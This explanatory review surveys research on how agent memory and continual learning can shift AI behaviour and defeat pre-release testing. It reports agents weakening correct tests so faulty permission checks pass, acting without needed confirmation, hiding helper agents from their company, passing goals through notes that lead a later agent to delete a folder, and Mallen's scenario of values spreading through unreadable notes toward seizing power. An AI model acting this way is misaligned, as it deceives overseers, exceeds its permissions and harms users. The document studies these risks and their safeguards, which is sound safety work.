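Herd compares an agent without memory to a person with severe amnesia, who could follow written instructions in an office but would never learn the job. When he wrote, he knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning. Agents now commonly write their own notes, so they have largely taken the first step toward doing so.

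### An agent that counts some AIs as people

Herd gives the example of an agent that is meant to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people, and concludes that "people" includes some animals or AIs. Suppose a company tells such an agent to reduce its computing bill and never to harm people. Every evening, the agent shuts down helper agents that have finished their work. Then one day, while summarising articles about animal minds, it concludes that anything with lasting memories and preferences is a person, and saves this as a note. That evening it reads the note, decides that some of the helpers are people, and leaves them running, although its instructions haven't changed. If it expects the company to disagree, it may also have a reason to hide them.

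Researchers could test whether the agent's beliefs or its goals have changed by giving it good evidence that the helpers have no preferences. If it protects them because it thinks they have preferences, this evidence should make it shut them down again, and only its beliefs have changed. If it protects them whatever it learns about them, it has acquired a new goal.

For the note to change the agent's behaviour, the agent must also decide for itself whom the word "people" covers. The company meant human beings, so an agent that tries to work out what the company meant could accept everything in the note and still shut the helpers down, or ask first.

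The helpers keep running whether a belief or a goal has changed, so the distinction matters more for detection and repair than for the immediate result. A check that compares the agent's goals with the original ones will miss a change that affects only a belief. A filter for false statements may miss it too, because the belief may be true. Herd gives the example of a child who becomes vegetarian after learning where meat comes from. But people can correct a belief with evidence or delete the note, whereas an agent with a new goal has a reason to protect that goal.

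### Experience that rewards bad habits

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) describes three ways learning after release could change an agent's goals: experience can reward bad habits, reflection can reorganise the agent's values, and values can spread between copies of a model.

When training a model, developers can remove tasks that encourage bad behaviour, but after release an agent learns from whatever its job rewards. The essay compares the agent to people who bill by the hour and gradually become less honest about their time.

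Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, observed something similar in a simulated customer-service agent that remembered its past actions and the ratings they received. They tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its safety was steady until round 60, when it collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. The case shows how a single event can start a habit, though ten queries are too few to measure the change in safety precisely.

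Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 sets of memories by hand, each showing good feedback for an action that would be wrong for a new request. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated the action in more than 60% of cases. In one case, a medical agent told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. Without the memories, none of the models took the wrong action.

In another experiment, a coding agent drew strategies from three rounds of ordinary bug fixing. With these strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, compared with 99.4% before. This comparison alone doesn't show whether the strategies caused the drop or whether any long text in the prompt would have.

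### Notes that outgrow their occasion

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from a reasonable request. If a customer says "no need to check with me" about an eight-dollar hairbrush, the agent might record in memory that the customer doesn't want to confirm purchases. A month later, it could book a non-refundable flight without asking.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested this with recent models. In one experiment, an agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it not to ask, and the agent finished the chore and wrote a note. The researchers then gave the note to a new session with a high-stakes task, in which the agent should have asked the user or run a check before acting. Other experiments used the same design with different memories. The table gives some of the largest effects.

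| What the agent wrote notes about | Model | Later behaviour | Without memory | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request not to ask for confirmation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Acts without a necessary check in a high-stakes coding task | Under 1% | 81% |
| A request for kindness after a painful event | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prefers the weaker of two poems when the user wrote it | 21% | 55% |
| A complaint about feedback that missed errors | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claims to find flaws in a sound argument | About 1% | 60% |
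| Ten legitimate repairs of outdated software tests | Claude Opus 4.8 | Cheats on a coding task with contradictory requirements | 29% | 74% |

In the legitimate repairs, the software was correct and the test was out of date, so changing the test was right. The agents then applied this lesson to correct tests. In one case, a faulty permission check gave administrator rights to unknown users. Agents with notes altered the test in 33 of 60 runs so that it no longer caught the fault, while agents without memory did so in none of 15. Most of the altered tests required the faulty behavior, so they would fail if someone later fixed the permission check.

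Some notes presented a temporary priority as a standing goal. When users said to prioritise speed "here", each model recorded speed as a standing goal in 77% to 99% of its notes. Only 32 of 575 notes limited the priority to that task.

Liang and colleagues explain the problem with a simple model in which a note either keeps its condition ("during this clean-up, act without asking") or drops it ("act without asking"). An agent that follows its notes exactly makes no mistakes with the first note, but with the second it acts wrongly in every later task outside the original situation. Real agents also apply notes more broadly than their wording allows. Even with the full transcript of the chore, which kept the condition, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of the high-stakes tasks.

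Better models may not solve this problem. Notes barely changed how often Claude Fable 5 cheated in the contradictory tasks (18% without them, 19% with them), but notes about poor feedback made it claim flaws in 54% of sound arguments. The experiments don't measure how often such failures happen in practice, because the researchers chose tasks where the old lesson didn't apply and loaded the memory every time.

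### Facts in the wrong context

A growing memory can also cause harm without changing an agent's values. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied office assistants that handled thousands of ordinary messages. One assistant had read that two employees would receive £15,000 and £25,000 in severance pay. It summarised these amounts as a range, and when a third employee asked what to expect, it promised £20,000.

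Counting failures over time would be misleading, because the incoming messages may become harder. When the researchers ran an agent without memory on emails from the months before the energy company Enron collapsed, its failures still increased. They therefore saved the memory after every 200 interactions and tested each saved version on the same 40 requests. They counted a failure only if the agent behaved safely without memory and the unsafe content could have come from what it retrieved.

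Failures became more common as memory grew. On two sets of simulated messages, the failure rate reached roughly 30% to 50% for memory systems that searched widely through past events, but stayed around 10% to 20% for one that kept only recent events. Shuffling the messages didn't remove the increase, so their content mattered more than their order. The researchers selected requests likely to cause failures, so these rates are higher than an ordinary user would see.

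They also tested agents that work directly on a user's computer. An agent would write a script that exposed passwords, save a note about the procedure, and follow the note later. Adding up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless memories made this more common in all seven combinations of model and scaffold. None of the agents pointed out the problem. The agents were copying their own past errors, and the additional memories seem to have made them less likely to question their earlier actions.

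### Ordinary learning and deliberate tampering

These failures can all happen without an attacker, whereas in memory poisoning someone plants false information or instructions, for example in a document, so that an agent will store them. *MemEvoBench* (2026) gives agents a mix of correct and misleading memories. It also covers biased user feedback, such as a user confirming that caffeine relieves headaches. A test like this measures how well agents handle bad memories, but not how often normal use creates them.

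The distinction affects which defences can work. A filter may detect a planted instruction to send money to a stranger. There is much less to detect in a note the agent wrote itself after a real customer told it not to ask for confirmation, because that note is harmful only when the agent applies it too widely.

### Reflection that reorganises values

An agent may also change its values by thinking about them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematisation" for the process in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Utilitarians, for example, begin with ordinary moral intuitions and come to care mainly about maximising welfare.

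Suppose a shopping agent has three rules: tell customers the truth, don't upset them, and complete their orders. When it has to tell a grieving customer that a gift won't arrive in time, it decides that all three rules exist to serve the customer's welfare and stores this conclusion in memory. The new principle usually leads to the same actions as the old rules. But if the agent later thinks a customer would be happier not knowing about a price increase, it may keep quiet. A test that used only familiar cases would miss the change.

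*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expects several things to prompt this kind of reflection:

- The agent's goals may conflict, as in the example.
- Developers may ask for it. Anthropic's published principles for Claude express the hope that the model will endorse its values after careful reflection.
- The agent may face a situation where nobody knows quite what people would want.
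- A new view of the world may undermine an old value. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that a person's identity over time is nothing more than psychological continuity, and inferred that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future and not at all about other people.

One objection is that an agent can think about how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile, and that developers could train it not to question its instructions. The essay argues in response that an agent has to question subgoals to plan well and may apply the same habit to its main goals. This shows that an agent could question its main goals but doesn't show that it is likely to, and the essay acknowledges that other researchers disagree.

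The evidence that memory can change an agent's goals is much weaker than the evidence for bad habits. Herd mentions a chatbot persona called Nova that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, and long conversations between models that ended in radical statements, but he hadn't examined these reports closely. No published experiment seems to show an agent reorganising its values during ordinary work, saving the result and then acting on it. Herd thinks that reflection might make an agent's values more stable, for better or worse, and that the outcome could depend heavily on the order of its experiences.

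### Values that spread between copies

If many copies of a model share a memory, one copy's conclusion can influence all the others. Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) that values which seek long-term influence are especially likely to spread in this way. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers will give models a lasting memory that many copies can use, because it makes them more useful.
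2. A few copies may sometimes want to influence the long-term future, even if most never do.
3. Such a copy has a reason to pass on its values, because later copies that share them will help to achieve its aims.
4. Some later copies will adopt the values they read about.
5. The values therefore become more common, and many values of this sort are dangerous.

He imagines a model that dislikes how its developer treats AIs. It occasionally leaves notes in a memory that people can't read, encouraging later copies to care about this too. Over many generations of notes, an occasional complaint might become a lasting goal, strong enough to motivate the model to take power from the developer.

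The claim about shared memory is the most secure. Coding agents that work on the same project already read the same file of notes. It is less certain that a model will develop such aims without prompting. The claim that influence-seeking values spread best also leaves out how later copies respond to them. Let *w* be the chance that a copy with a certain value writes it down, *n* the number of later copies that read the note, and *a* the chance that each one adopts the value. The value spreads if

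*w* × *n* × *a* > 1

Suppose each note has 20 readers. A copy that wants influence writes a note 90% of the time, but only 5% of readers adopt its aim, so it passes the aim to an average of 0.9 other copies and the aim dies out. A copy with a harmless-looking habit of skipping confirmation writes the habit into a note only 10% of the time, but 80% of readers adopt it. That copy passes the habit to an average of 1.6 others, so the habit spreads even though no copy wants it to. These numbers are invented, but they show that a value can die out even if it motivates copies to spread it, because too many readers reject it.

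Wanting long-term influence isn't always harmful. For example, a copy might want all later copies to be honest with users. Mallen acknowledges that the aim in his own example may be justified, and in 2025 he called the whole risk speculative because nobody had seen a clear case.

### A test of goals passing through memory

Das, Tay and colleagues tested whether a goal can pass from one agent to another through memory in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026). They gave an agent an unwanted goal that it couldn't carry out in its current session, for example because it lacked permission. They then gave the first agent's memory to a second agent with an ordinary prompt, an unrelated task and the missing permission. In one scenario, the first agent believed that a folder was a security risk but couldn't delete it. The second agent was supposed to save some code, but it deleted the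 folder, which held the team's only copy of its operating instructions.

Across 20 scenarios and ten models, when the first agent's prompt stated a goal and told it to leave a note, it wrote down the goal and the second agent carried it out in 58% of runs. This happened in 18% of runs when the prompt described only what the first agent valued, and never when the prompt was normal. Clearly harmful goals were passed on less often than goals that were merely unwanted in context (48% versus 68% with the explicit prompt).

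The researchers also tested ten combinations of model and scenario with up to 100 unrelated sessions after the first agent's session and before the second's. The goal faded in the three most harmful scenarios. In one of these, an agent in one of the intervening sessions recognised the note as malicious and added a warning for later sessions. In most cases outside these three, the second agent still acted on the goal after 100 sessions.

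These results support the claim that memory can carry goals, and the lower rates for harmful goals support the claim that later agents resist some of them. They don't show how often models would develop such goals by themselves, because an automated search found the prompts that produced the behaviour. The second agent may also have treated the note as a legitimate instruction without adopting the first agent's values.

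### Why tests before release become less informative

Developers and government institutes usually test a fixed model. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that this works because users receive the same model that was tested. If the model's weights change as it learns from users, the test results gradually stop applying to it.

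Suppose a coding assistant refuses to explain how to exploit a security flaw, and a user replies that she is a security professional. Most users who say this are telling the truth, so the assistant learns that giving in after a refusal usually satisfies people. After thousands of conversations, it may refuse far less often than it did in testing, even though nobody has attacked it.

The initiative limits this warning to changes in weights, but Liang and colleagues' experiments show that text memories create the same problem. Testers who started with an empty memory would have considered Sonnet 4.6 safe on the high-stakes tasks and missed the failures its notes caused.

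Testers can create artificial memories, but Mallen doubts that they can reproduce months of real use, in which each note affects what the agent does next and what it writes down later. Tests can also miss rare events. Suppose one deployment in 1,000 includes an event that starts a bad habit, like the refund in Shao and colleagues' simulation. Testers who simulate 200 deployments have an 82% chance of never seeing it (0.999²⁰⁰). If the developer then releases a million agents, about 1,000 will experience it.

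Repeating the tests after release would help, but it takes money and staff time, and the testing team may already be working on the next model. An agent that learns from the tests might also learn to recognise them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues avoided this by testing copies of the memory and saving nothing from the tests. Memory also weakens the safeguard of removing dangerous information from training data, because an agent can find that information later and remember it.

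### Readable notes and changed weights

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers all these risks much more severe when people can't read what an agent has learned and nothing limits how far it can move from the version that developers tested. On both counts, text notes with fixed weights are usually among the safer designs, and unrestricted weight changes are the riskiest.

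| | Text notes with fixed weights | Unrestricted weight changes |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a bad lesson | Delete the note and anything based on it | Restore an earlier version and lose what it learned since |
| Original safety training | Stays in the weights, though notes can override it | New learning can overwrite it |
| Copying what the agent learned | Copy the files | Copy the weights |

Shao and colleagues found that safety training gradually eroded in models that trained themselves on their own coding tasks. Additional safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original level.

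But people can read a note without recognising the danger in it. When Liang and colleagues rated how broadly each note was worded, the ratings didn't consistently predict how often the note led to unsafe actions. Mallen adds that text might carry hidden meanings.

Text is also easier to copy. If everything an agent has learned is in a few files, it could copy them and start new agents with the same memories and goals, without stealing the model's weights. According to the essay, this is still less worrying than values spreading through a shared memory that nobody can read.

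The safer design may also be less capable. The researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a system could not invent whole new fields of knowledge using only its context window and would have to change its weights. According to the essay, companies might therefore sell agents with readable memories while using less restricted agents for their own research.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to tell agents to treat memories as references and decide independently. In Shao and colleagues' hand-written cases, this instruction reduced the average rate of unsafe actions from 71.8% to 51.4%. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

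Better records could help an agent judge whether a memory applies. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, list six properties that designers should consider for everything an agent stores. For the customer's remark about the hairbrush, a careful record might look like this:

| Property | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What allows this to influence an action? | The customer's own remark |
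| Scope | Where does it apply? | The order for the eight-dollar brush |
| Mutability | Can it change or expire? | It expires when the order is complete |
| Provenance | Where did it come from? | The conversation on 3 March |
| Recoverability | Can people undo it and its effects? | Delete the note and any summary that used it |
| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a rule or a command? | A preference about one purchase |

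This takes more storage and effort, and an agent may still ignore the limits, as the results with full transcripts show. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works and found that researchers had paid more attention to storing and retrieving information than to governing, deleting or undoing it.

Another model can check each note before the agent saves it. In Das and colleagues' experiments, this check roughly halved the spread of unwanted goals. It worked better on openly harmful notes than on notes that resembled ordinary policies. Removing the memory tool reduced the spread further but didn't end it, because agents could still leave ordinary files for one another.

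Checks can also run when the agent retrieves a memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' monitor caught at least 97% of the failures before the agent responded, but judging by its scores, about half of its warnings were false alarms. Each false alarm may deprive the agent of a useful memory or require a person to review the case.

Mallen suggests limiting how far a value can spread by giving groups of agents separate memories or by deleting memories regularly. Both measures lose some of the learning that makes memory useful. He also suggests having a copy of the model without the shared memory monitor the others. Bad notes can't influence this copy, but it may lack the context to recognise a bad action.

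For models that change their weights, the Oxford initiative proposes new tests once a model has moved past a set limit from its tested version. It also proposes detailed logs of what the model learned, separate components for safety and learning, and continuous certification. It says none of these ideas is fully developed. A spending limit in the payment code still applies whatever an agent has learned, unless the agent can change that code.

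### Agents that learn from correction

The same ability can improve an agent's alignment. If the customer explains that "natural" also meant no plastic handle, an agent with memory can apply this to every later order, which brings its interpretation of the goal closer to what she wanted. An agent without memory would repeat the mistake until someone rewrote its instructions.

Developers could use memory to correct agents soon after they misbehave in a new situation, which might work better than adding another rule to the prompt. A record of past actions could also help an honest agent explain what it did and why, after the original text has left its context window. If an agent's notes are readable, people can monitor them as well as its reasoning. One commenter on *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggested that an agent's choice of what to remember may reveal its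 values better than its answers do, because the choice is harder to fake.

Reflection might also help an agent see what separate corrections have in common. However, it is still unclear whether methods that teach agents new skills after release will work as well for teaching them what people want. A skill often has a clear test of success, whereas a high rating from a customer may only mean that the customer was pleased about a refund.
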